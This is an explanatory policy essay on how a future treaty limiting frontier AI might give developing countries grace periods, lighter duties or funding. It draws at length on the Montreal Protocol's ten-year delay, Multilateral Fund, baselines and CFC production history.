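# Grace periods and differentiated obligations for developing countries in AI agreements

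## What grace periods do in treaties, and what an AI agreement would limit

A grace period in a treaty is a fixed time during which a party (a state that has joined the treaty) may delay complying with a rule that already binds other parties. Negotiators use grace periods mainly to bring in poorer countries, which may share a treaty's aims but lack the money, technology or officials to meet its terms at once. The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with its controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. World trade rules on patents also gave extra time to the least-developed countries (LDCs), which the United Nations lists as the poorest and most vulnerable. Governments and researchers are now discussing international limits on the most capable artificial intelligence, and face the same question of how to get poorer states to join.

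Suppose twenty states agree to cap the size of the AI models that companies may train. A company that wants a larger one can rent a data centre in a non-party, a state outside the treaty, and sell the results back over the internet. This is called leakage, the movement of a restricted good or activity from places that limit it to places that do not, or back again illegally. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, noted in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) that AI consists of intangible goods and services that people can copy and deploy virtually anywhere. Few of the poorest countries could host a very large training run today, because the data centres need enormous and uninterrupted supplies of electricity. The more immediate risk comes from non-parties with cheap energy and spare capital.

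States with little AI, however, see little reason to accept a limit on it. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) argues that most governments are concerned first with how to obtain the technology and only second with how to govern it. He expects most nations to reject any binding regime under which the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". An agreement confined to the leaders would leave outsiders free to undo it, and they would want something in return for joining.

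### More time, lighter duties, and money or technology

Treaties offer poorer countries three kinds of help, which are easy to confuse because the same treaty often contains more than one. A grace period gives these countries more time to come under the same rule as every other party. If compliance costs a country the same sum every year indefinitely, a ten-year delay cuts the present value of that cost by about 39 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent. The yearly cost may also fall during the delay, as richer countries pay to develop substitutes. But the restricted activity continues, and may grow, until the delay ends.

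Lighter duties differ in content or strictness, and they need not have an end date. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, only developed countries accepted numerical limits on their emissions. The wider term "differentiated obligations" covers all duties under one treaty that differ between groups of parties in timing, content or strictness, so a grace period is a differentiated obligation that expires. Differentiation can also favour the stronger side. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbade every other party to acquire them.

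Giving developing countries money and technology changes who bears the cost of a rule, but not the rule itself or the date it takes effect. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a share in peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Stauffacher treats this as a model for AI but also a warning, since many in the Global South think the nuclear powers never properly kept the promise. He thinks an AI version would convince nobody unless the access were "real, funded, and early".

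The choice between these devices matters because each can fail differently. Extra time does little for a country that will be no better able to comply in ten years than it is now. A permanent exemption creates a permanent risk of leakage. Funding can build the capacity to comply, but a government that depends on it can fairly blame missed deadlines on donors when they pay late.

The usual justification for treating parties differently is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, all states share a duty to deal with a global problem but do not owe the same effort. The declaration bases the difference on how much each state contributed to the damage and on what technology and money it has. These two grounds can point to different countries, because a state's wealth does not always match the harm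 it has caused. In climate policy, contribution is largely a matter of past emissions, because greenhouse gases have built up over more than a century. Most of the harm that a limit on advanced AI models would aim to prevent has not happened, so contribution would have to mean building the risky systems now, which only a few companies in a few countries do. The second ground, ability to act, is easier to apply to AI. Stauffacher observes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator and many lack even a basic data protection framework.

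### What an AI agreement would restrict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the category changes as the technology improves. Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

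A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Regulators like using training compute because they can estimate it before a model exists, whereas they can test abilities only afterwards. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. For a binding global agreement, Stauffacher proposes a line between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, together with demonstrated abilities well beyond the prior state of the art. The model in the example above would fall under the European presumption but not the global rule.

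He takes the design from banking regulation. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left other banks to national supervisors. The binding part of his AI agreement would likewise cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and reporting, and national governments would decide the rest.

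Stauffacher wants such a threshold to impose the same duties on American, Chinese, European and open models, and thinks this neutrality would let rivals negotiate. In practice, states' obligations would still differ, because the threshold would bind AI-producing states, where companies train frontier models, and require almost nothing of AI-using states, which only use them. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed number gradually loses its connection with capability. Stauffacher would have a UN scientific panel review the number on a fixed schedule.

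Besides training runs, some proposed international agreements would control chips, the specialised processors that do the computing. Chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers, and UNCTAD cites an estimate that Nvidia alone held 90 percent of the market for graphics processors in late 2024. Inspectors can count chips in a building far more easily than they can find a copied file. Other proposals would prohibit some research, particularly work that lets developers reach dangerous abilities with less compute. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce, since this research may need only a few people and leave little outward trace.

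A limit on the release of models would affect poorer countries most directly. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall it after publication, and users can remove its safeguards. It is also the cheapest way for a country without frontier developers to get capable AI of its own. Stauffacher reckons that adapting open models to local languages, legal systems, farming and health care delivers most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost of training from scratch. Chinese companies release several leading open-weight models, and two Swiss universities have published one, Apertus, along with its data and training method. Most AI-using states already have access to open models but could not carry out giant training runs, so a ban on open release would take more from them than a cap on those runs.

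### Which duties could wait

A grace period is useful to a country only if the duty it delays would be a burden now. Existing voluntary commitments by governments and companies give a fair idea of what a treaty might contain. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, nine governments and nine companies promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, the sharing of information on serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. The governments recognised a need for clearer law on liability for large-scale damage. The developers agreed to disclose the known risks of their models and to build mechanisms for shutting them down, including during training and internal use. They acknowledged the danger that people will remove safeguards from open models, but wanted to preserve the benefits of openness.

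Grace periods are best suited to duties that require new institutions. A small ministry cannot set up a model-testing laboratory, an incident-reporting office and a register of data centres in its first year of membership. If it took five years, other parties would lose some information but fairly little overall. An incident may start in a state that does not yet report them, so negotiators could ask for a single emergency contact from the outset and leave the full reporting system for later.

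A country with no frontier developers would give up almost nothing by accepting duties on them immediately, and a delay would mainly help a company looking for somewhere to move. Outright prohibitions leave even less room for a grace period. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that countries begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). No government would openly ask for a ten-year delay before accepting such a ban. The hardest cases are limits on open release and on large data centres, where a delay would be valuable to the country but risky for everyone else.

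### The state of negotiations in December 2026

No binding global limit on frontier AI exists. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe may join. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI, but expects its exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to weaken it. China did not take part in the negotiations.

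The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed on less. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

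Leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission, among them the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published in September. It asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and enable verification, which is milder than the call for binding international oversight that Garekar (2026) described in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Sierra Leone, an LDC, signed the Paris declaration in November. The United States and China signed neither document.

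Many countries had no part in the earlier rounds of AI diplomacy. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, looked at seven prominent non-UN initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. The seven were agreements or declarations of the OECD, the G20, the G7, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe, and the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 44 countries had joined one or two, according to draft slides on the UNCTAD website.

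The figure of 118 covers only some AI initiatives, though people often quote it as if these countries had no voice on AI anywhere. It leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and it does not count a country as taking part merely because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union. The slides place nine of the 118 among the top sixty AI nations, so not all of them were technologically weak. Apart from the Council of Europe's convention, the initiatives were voluntary, so the absent countries escaped few legal duties by staying out, but they had no hand in writing texts on which a later treaty may draw.

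In August 2025, the General Assembly tried to include more countries in AI governance by creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, 2026). It presented a preliminary report at the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 from over 100 countries. By either count, the Dialogue involved far more states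 than any of the seven earlier initiatives.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance does not negotiate limits, and its mandate excludes military AI, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* explains. The delegations divided over human rights, which the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention in its statement. They said little about where states might deal with threats to peace and security, but according to EJIL: Talk!, they shared an interest in universal access to AI and in the ability to govern it. The co-chairs' summary also recorded calls for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports. At the meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network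 for building AI capacity, which *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists among the tasks awaiting his successor. The UN has begun to discuss money and technology before its members have agreed on any limit that poorer countries might need more time to meet. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

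## The ozone treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries

Unlike the UN's talks on AI, the Montreal Protocol began with limits and added funding later. In 1987 its negotiators agreed limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They gave developing countries a ten-year delay and promised them help, but did not specify an amount. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund.

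CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Protocol also covers halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Some of these chemicals destroy far more ozone than others, so the treaty weights each tonne by its ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11, a common refrigerant, has a potential of 1, and a tonne of a halon with a potential of 10 counts as ten tonnes. Officials can calculate a party's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so they don't have to track every refrigerator.

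### Who qualified, and how much they could use

Article 5 of the treaty contains the special rules for developing countries. A developing country entitled to the later schedule is called an Article 5 party, and every other party is a non-Article 5 party. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which runs the treaty's secretariat, publishes both the original 1987 text of *Article 5* and the current version, which later meetings expanded.

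To qualify for the delay, a party had to be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person a year. It could meet this test on the day it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999, so a developing country above the limit could qualify later by cutting its use. Income was not part of the test. UNEP's *The Reporting of Data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) lists 1989 consumption as 1.46 kilograms per person in the United States, 1.56 in Japan and 0.07 in Brazil.

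A party that qualified under Article 5 could delay its compliance by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". The phrase implied that a country should use the extra time to supply its own people, not to build up exports. Most developing countries made no CFCs and had to import them, so factories in richer countries could exceed their own limits to supply Article 5 parties. If a party could not obtain enough of the chemicals during the delay, Article 5 also allowed it to notify the secretariat, and the other parties would then consider what to do at their next meeting.

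The limit of 0.3 kilograms per person was also a cap on consumption during the delay. A country of 10 million people could consume up to 3,000 weighted tonnes a year, so if it had been using 500 tonnes, it could legally increase its consumption sixfold. China had about 1.1 billion people, so its cap was around 330,000 tonnes, more than seven times the 45,000 it consumed in 1989 and close to the 363,000 consumed in the United States. *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* (Talbot, 1992) cites an estimate that world CFC production would have more than doubled if China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had all joined and used their full allowance.

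The cap was generous, and the rules for countries that exceeded it were lenient. Under *Decision IV/15*, a developing country that went over the cap could ask the parties to consider its case. They would look for an "amicable solution", such as a schedule of reductions with technical and financial help.

When the delay ended, each party needed a baseline, the past level of production or consumption from which its required cuts are counted. For an Article 5 party's consumption of CFCs, this was the lower of two figures:

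Baseline = min(average consumption in 1995–97, 0.3 kg × population)

If the country of 10 million people consumed 1,000 tonnes in 1995, 1,200 in 1996 and 1,400 in 1997, its baseline would be the average, 1,200 tonnes. If it had averaged 3,300 tonnes, its baseline would be capped at 3,000.

The richer parties used 1986, the year before negotiators signed the treaty, as their baseline year, so none could raise its baseline afterward. The developing countries' baseline years were still eight to ten years away, so a government that expected its industry to grow had a reason to let consumption rise until 1997. In several countries, CFC production did grow before the limits took effect.

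### The two CFC schedules side by side

Each schedule began with a freeze, after which a party could not exceed its baseline. The table combines the dates in UNEP's *Annex A* with the extra production that UNEP's *Article 2A* allowed richer countries for supplying Article 5 parties. The first two percentage columns show how much of its baseline a party could still produce or consume.

| From | Non-Article 5 parties | Article 5 parties | Extra production in non-Article 5 parties to supply Article 5 parties |
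|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100% (freeze) | No cuts, cap of 0.3 kg per person | Up to 10% of 1986 production |
| 1 January 1994 | 25% | No cuts, same cap | Up to 10% of 1986 production |
| 1 January 1996 | 0% | No cuts, same cap | Average amount made for this purpose in 1995–97 |
| 1 July 1999 | 0% | 100% (freeze) | Same average |
| 1 January 2003 | 0% | 100% | 80% of that average |
| 1 January 2005 | 0% | 50% | 50% of that average |
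| 1 January 2007 | 0% | 15% | 15% of that average |
| 1 January 2010 | 0% | 0% | None |

A developing country with a baseline of 1,200 tonnes of CFCs could consume that amount each year from July 1999, 600 tonnes from 2005, 180 from 2007 and nothing from 2010. Both developed and developing countries could ask for exemptions for essential uses.

The developing countries' freeze on CFCs came exactly ten years after the richer countries' freeze, but their final deadline came fourteen years later. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed that richer countries would cut CFCs by 50 percent by 1995, 85 percent by 1997 and completely by 2000. Adding ten years to each date gives 2005, 2007 and 2010. In 1992 the parties brought the richer countries' final deadline forward to 1996. A review in 1995 still set the developing countries' deadlines by adding ten years to the London dates, which no longer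 applied to the richer countries.

The parties could change those dates without a new treaty. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that they can use "adjustments", which bind every party without separate ratification, to tighten limits on chemicals already under control. Under a rule the parties adopted in London, an adjustment needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. Developing countries could therefore block earlier deadlines for themselves, and richer countries could block later ones.

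The parties departed from the ten-year delay for some chemicals they controlled later. One example is hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many applications but still damage ozone. Article 5 parties had to freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013 and must end it by 2030, except for a small amount allowed until 2040, mostly to service old equipment.

### The London deal and the Multilateral Fund

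The 1987 treaty had promised developing countries access to substitutes, along with subsidies, credits and guarantees to help pay for them, but did not specify who would pay or how much. By DeSombre's count, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC-using developing countries that had joined by the time of the London negotiations. By one estimate from the period, India and China alone would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008, so a treaty without them would eventually have failed. In London, Britain said that industrialised countries had a duty to help poorer ones with technology and extra costs, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

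China and India were both investing in the technology that the treaty would phase out. China had put money into twelve CFC plants when fewer than one in ten Chinese families owned a refrigerator, Talbot reports, and India's CFC use was growing by 30 percent a year. In 1987 a pound of CFC-11 cost about $0.50, while industry expected a leading substitute to cost $3 in 1994. The substitutes also required new equipment. Ten more years would postpone these costs but not remove them. In 1989 China's environment commissioner, Liu Ming-Pu, said that his country would not take part without support.

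In London the parties agreed on a fund of $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. The United States pledged a quarter of the total. It had opposed a new fund until a few weeks before the meeting, partly because it feared having to pay for global warming next, and the parties added a clause saying that the fund set no precedent. Developing countries thought the sum too small. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said that India expected to receive $40 million but might face a bill of $600 million. Others pointed out that governments would collect about $8 billion in taxes on CFCs over the next five years.

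Technology was harder to settle. India and China wanted guaranteed access to the substitutes, and delegates from India, Malaysia and other countries accused the United States of "economic imperialism" for making them give up American CFC technology without assuring them of a replacement. The industrialised countries refused to waive patents. They offered a right of appeal for countries that did not receive effective technology, and Western companies proposed joint ventures to make substitutes in India. DuPont, the largest American producer, would join one only if it kept control of the technology. The heads of the Indian and Chinese delegations still left London promising to recommend that their governments join the treaty.

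China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. DeSombre credits the fund, which became known as the Multilateral Fund. UNEP's *Article 10* requires it to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance and to add to other aid rather than replace it. An incremental cost is what a country pays beyond what it would have spent anyway. If a refrigerator factory must spend $1.5 million on a CFC-free production line but would have spent $300,000 on routine replacements, the incremental cost is $1.2 million, from which the Fund may deduct savings such as lower running costs. According to UNEP's list of eligible costs, the parties intended these payments as an incentive for early adoption, so the Fund encouraged factories to convert during the years when Article 5 allowed their governments to wait.

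Developing and developed countries hold equal numbers of seats on the Fund's executive committee. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme from the agencies that were to carry out its projects, because it found the plans confusing and overlapping. By early 1999, donors had contributed more than $847 million and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects.

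The London Amendment also changed the terms on which developing countries would comply. Paragraph 5 of Article 5 now provides that their compliance "will depend upon" effective financial cooperation and transfer of technology. Paragraph 6 covers a party that expects, for example, to miss its 50 percent cut because the Fund has paid too little or too late. The party may notify the secretariat in writing that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply. The secretariat must send copies to the other parties, which decide what to do at their next meeting. Under paragraph 7, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime, but the notice does not by itself release the country from its obligation.

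Developing countries soon used the link between money and compliance as leverage. In 1993, ten of them, including China, India and Brazil, expressed concern about the Fund's "critical financial situation" in a statement to that year's meeting, published as UNEP's *Annex V*. DeSombre reports that in 1999 Malaysia warned that its CFC phase-out would fall behind schedule unless donors provided more money.

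### The ban on trade with non-parties

The treaty also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. UNEP's *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1 January 1990. The original *Article 4* barred Article 5 parties from exporting these chemicals to non-parties from 1993, so that a country could not use its grace period to supply outsiders. Parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list would ban imports of those products from non-parties. A country that stayed out could therefore lose export markets for goods such as refrigerators, as well as its supply of CFCs.

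A non-party could avoid these restrictions by supplying data showing that it followed the treaty's rules. Colombia did this until the treaty took effect for it, according to UNEP's 1993 report. The restrictions therefore put pressure on countries to accept the limits even if they had not yet formally joined.

Joining the treaty was the obvious way for countries that used CFCs but did not make them to guarantee supplies. China and India could make their own, and DeSombre points out that if they had stayed out, they could also have supplied other non-parties and formed a separate trading bloc. Trade pressure on the smaller importers therefore depended on getting the large producers to join first, and those producers wanted money.

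### How much the delay contributed

The order of events gives some idea of what each inducement achieved. The treaty offered the delay from 1987, but DeSombre judges that it was "insufficient to convince most developing countries to join" while the promises of aid remained vague. China and India stayed out even after the ban on imports from non-parties took effect in January 1990. They joined within two years of the London deal, which offered them money without lengthening the ten-year delay. The treaty had 57 parties around the time of the London meeting and 123 by August 1993, though some of the new parties were states formed in the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia.

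This is good evidence that the delay alone could not bring in the large producers, but weaker evidence that money alone would have, because other things changed at the same time. New measurements had shown that ozone loss was worse than scientists had expected, and substitutes were coming onto the market. The London amendments also replaced a 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out, which made membership more expensive and gave developing countries more reason to insist on payment.

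After 1990, the treaty offered developing countries both money and a delay, so none had to choose between them. DeSombre thinks the treaty would have been politically impossible without different deadlines. That seems right for countries with young CFC industries, since even a generous fund could not have converted thousands of factories by 1996. The delay also let these countries wait while companies elsewhere developed substitutes. DuPont had stopped looking for most of them in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when international controls looked likely. Some substitutes initially sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced.

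The delay mattered less to some countries than to others. Mexico, a CFC producer, joined before there was a fund, and both Mexico and Venezuela showed early interest in following the richer countries' schedule. For China and India, money seems to have been decisive, with the delay making the eventual obligations manageable. For small importers, access to supplies may have been enough. An AI agreement that offered large developing countries only more time would repeat the terms that China and India refused before 1990.

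### Keeping, losing and giving up the status

At first, the parties often could not apply the 0.3-kilogram test because they did not know how much a country consumed. By August 1993 the secretariat had confirmed 39 developing countries as Article 5 parties and had classified another 40 temporarily because their data were incomplete or missing. Many governments had no system for counting imports of particular chemicals, and UNEP found that figures were good mainly where a country had completed a national programme with help from the Fund.

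In October 1994 the parties tied the grace period to reporting. Under *Decision VI/5*, as published by UNEP, a country could hold temporary status for two years, and for up to two more if it sought help from the Fund's executive committee and the committee that reviews compliance. Once the Fund had approved a country's national programme and the money to run an ozone office, the country had one year to report its base-year data (figures for the first year the treaty covered) or lose the status, unless the parties decided otherwise. If a country lost its status, the Fund would finish paying for projects it had already approved but would approve no new ones.

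These deadlines were less strict than they looked. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on Information Provided by the Parties* (2001) shows that twelve countries still had temporary status in August 2001, nearly seven years later. Nine of them, including Albania, Angola and Haiti, had not reported data for any year from 1986 to 1999. All nine had asked for help, and UNEP was still preparing their national programmes, so the one-year period had not started. *Decision XV/17*, on UNEP's website, shows that by 2003 Cambodia, Nauru, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Suriname had reported data and lost their temporary status, while four others had still reported nothing. The threat of losing the status was useful mainly because the Fund also paid for staff who could collect the data.

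In 1993 the parties refused Article 5 status to six richer developing countries because each consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person: Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UNEP, *Decision V/4*). The same decision admitted Malta and Bahrain, whose consumption had fallen below that limit. Oddly, this meant a wealthy state could gain a right to delay by reducing its consumption. Singapore, which had already cut its consumption from about 6,500 tonnes in 1986 to 1,500 in 1989, could qualify by cutting further. By 2001 the secretariat was listing both Singapore and South Korea as Article 5 parties.

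The parties responded by treating extra time and funding separately. Decision VI/5 allowed a reclassified country to use whatever remained of the ten-year delay and excused it from contributing to the Fund. It also urged such countries not to ask the Fund to pay for their national programmes, unless missing data had caused the original misclassification. Singapore and South Korea could therefore keep the later deadlines without competing with poorer countries for grants. UNEP's *Decisions on definitions and classification* shows that South Africa's status and its access to money also came up separately, in 1997 and 2007.

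Under Article 5, countries do not automatically graduate, or lose their special status, when they stop meeting the criteria for it. A country that grew rich after 1999 could keep its status indefinitely. *Appendix E to Subpart A of Part 82*, the US government's list of Article 5 parties, still included the United Arab Emirates in the version FindLaw last updated in January 2025. Countries have left the group by asking to. Slovenia left in 2000, followed by Malta and Cyprus. Romania took on the full obligations from 2008 under UNEP's *Decision XIX/19*, and Croatia from 2014 under UNEP's *Decision XXV/16*. All five had joined the European Union or were preparing to, which gave them a reason to leave that most developing countries lack.

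### The record in 2010

In 2000, DeSombre still considered it an open question whether developing countries would meet their deadlines, and at what price. The first results were encouraging. In 1999, the year of the freeze, CFC consumption in the Article 5 parties that reported data was 24 percent below their combined baseline and production was 10 percent below, according to UNEP's 2001 report. Nineteen Article 5 parties had not reported for that year.

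When a country exceeded its limits, the usual response was a plan for returning to compliance, with continued aid. In one group of decisions published by UNEP, the parties also warned countries that exporters might have to stop supplying them with CFCs if they failed to return to compliance in time. This threat was credible against importers, but not against countries that made their own CFCs.

By 1 January 2010, Article 5 parties had almost entirely stopped producing and importing new CFCs, as the schedule required. The main exemption was for inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases. The Montreal Protocol's *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (2013) still allowed some CFCs for this purpose in 2014. By then richer countries had provided more than $3 billion through the Multilateral Fund, according to UNEP. Because the treaty limits production and trade, people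 could keep using refrigerators and air conditioners that already contained CFCs, and these continued to leak after the deadline.

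## Building capacity before limits apply: CFC plants and AI chips

Developing countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs by 2010, but several greatly expanded production first. The Montreal Protocol allowed this, and its baseline rule gave them a reason to do it. Their later allowances depended on how much they produced and consumed in 1995–97, so making more CFCs in those years let a country make more afterwards.

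The CFC schedule shows how large the reward was. Suppose a country makes one extra tonne in each of the three baseline years, which raises its baseline by one tonne. It may then make an extra tonne a year during the freeze, which lasted five and a half years, half a tonne a year in 2005 and 2006, and 0.15 tonnes a year from 2007 to 2009:

(5.5 × 1) + (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.15) = 6.95 tonnes

Three extra tonnes therefore allowed a country to make almost seven more. This permission was useful only to a country that expected to want the CFCs, but in the early 1990s most countries with growing industries did.

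### How much production grew

China expanded its CFC production the most. Its output rose from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996, or about 26 percent a year, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime. Growth began early in the grace period. By 1991, consumption of CFCs and halons had risen by 54 percent in the Article 5 parties that sent figures to UNEP. It had doubled in China and tripled in Thailand, but fallen in Egypt, the Philippines and Venezuela.

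UNEP reported that developing countries operating under Article 5 made 119 percent more CFCs in 1999 than in 1986, while the other parties made 95 percent less. UNEP's figures imply that developing countries' output rose from roughly 45,000 tonnes to 97,000, while the other parties' output fell from about 1 million tonnes to 50,000. The growth offset only about one-twentieth of the fall, and world production dropped by some 86 percent. But by 1999 developing countries were making about two-thirds of the world's CFCs, so the treaty's success depended on what they did next.

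It is harder to show that anyone expanded production to raise a baseline. If governments had done so, output should have risen during the baseline years. The table gives CFC production in weighted tonnes for the five largest producers among the Article 5 parties, from UNEP's *Information provided by the Parties in accordance with Article 7* (2005).

| | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
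| China | 46,672 | 44,016 | 50,324 | 47,004 |
| India | 21,780 | 22,460 | 23,658 | 22,632 |
| Mexico | 15,737 | 8,959 | 8,431 | 11,042 |
| Brazil | 11,751 | 9,434 | 9,362 | 10,182 |
| South Korea | 9,746 | 8,621 | 9,239 | 9,202 |
| All Article 5 parties | 115,192 | 100,777 | 109,684 | 108,551 |

Combined production was 5 percent lower in 1997 than in 1995. China's rose by 14 percent in the final year, which fits the incentive, but Mexico's and Brazil's fell. Mexico's baseline was still 31 percent above its 1997 output because one high year raised the average.

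Ordinary demand explains much of the earlier growth. China's consumption of all ozone-depleting chemicals grew by more than 12 percent a year from 1986 to 1997, according to the World Bank (2014), which ran the largest phase-out project there. Industry was expanding quickly, making the chemicals was increasingly profitable, and the alternatives could not yet compete. Chinese factories would probably have expanded under any baseline rule that left them free to do so. Because the baseline would be based on future levels, the government had little reason to restrain them, and their growth increased China's allowance whether or not anyone had planned it.

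### Paying factories to close

In March 1999, a few months before the freeze, the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years to close all its CFC production capacity. India got a similar agreement for $82 million that November, which also covered the eventual closure of its HCFC plants. Both agreements appear in UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999). The payments come to about $3.20 per kilogram of China's baseline output and $3.60 per kilogram of India's. In 1997, Chinese traders offered a common CFC for export at around $2 a kilogram, so China's compensation equalled roughly 19 months of sales at that price.

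The Fund had learned to pay for results across an entire industry. An earlier World Bank project in China had financed individual companies, which was slow and did not control the national total. A country could close one factory with the Fund's money while another expanded. According to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995), the Fund was supporting strategies for whole sectors by 1995, partly to prevent this. Under the later World Bank project, Chinese companies bid for phase-out contracts, which went to those that asked for the least money per kilogram. China closed its last six CFC plants on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early.

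The Fund also tried not to subsidise factories that served richer markets. It paid the full incremental cost for a company that exported up to 10 percent of its production to non-Article 5 countries. Above that, it reduced the grant by the export share minus 10 percentage points, so a company that exported 40 percent lost 30 percent of its grant. A company that exported more than 70 percent got nothing, with an exception for farm and fish products.

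Even so, a larger industry could claim more money. At $3.20 a kilogram, China's 1986 output would have earned about $14 million in compensation, less than a tenth of what it received. In *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund*, a master's report in economics, Tieszen (2010) argues that China stood to turn its position as the largest user in the developing world into "windfall gains". By July 2009 China had received $851 million for all its projects, a third of the Fund's money. But it also accounted for 59 percent of the tonnage the main recipients had agreed to phase out, so donors paid less per tonne there than elsewhere.

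The prospect of payment probably did not cause most of the CFC expansion, because China had invested in a dozen plants before the Fund existed, and the Fund approved the money for closing them only after the baseline years were over. Makers of HCFCs, the partial replacements for CFCs, could see that the Fund had paid to close CFC plants. In 2013 the Fund offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production, and UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reported that this included retiring surplus capacity that was not in use. By paying to retire idle capacity, donors came close to directly rewarding producers for having built too much.

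The 2013 agreement set strict conditions. The Fund would verify China's progress before each further payment and subtract any interest China earned on the money, according to UNEP (2013). China also promised that subsidised plants would not switch to making HCFCs as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), a use the treaty does not limit.

The Fund has since adopted a more direct remedy for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many uses. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to reduce them. Factory owners cannot claim the cost of converting production lines added after a cut-off date. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) gives this date as 1 January 2020 for developing countries with baseline years of 2020–22, and 1 January 2024 for those with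 baseline years of 2024–26. However, output from these later lines during the baseline years still adds to the country's allowance, so the rule removes only the financial reward for late expansion.
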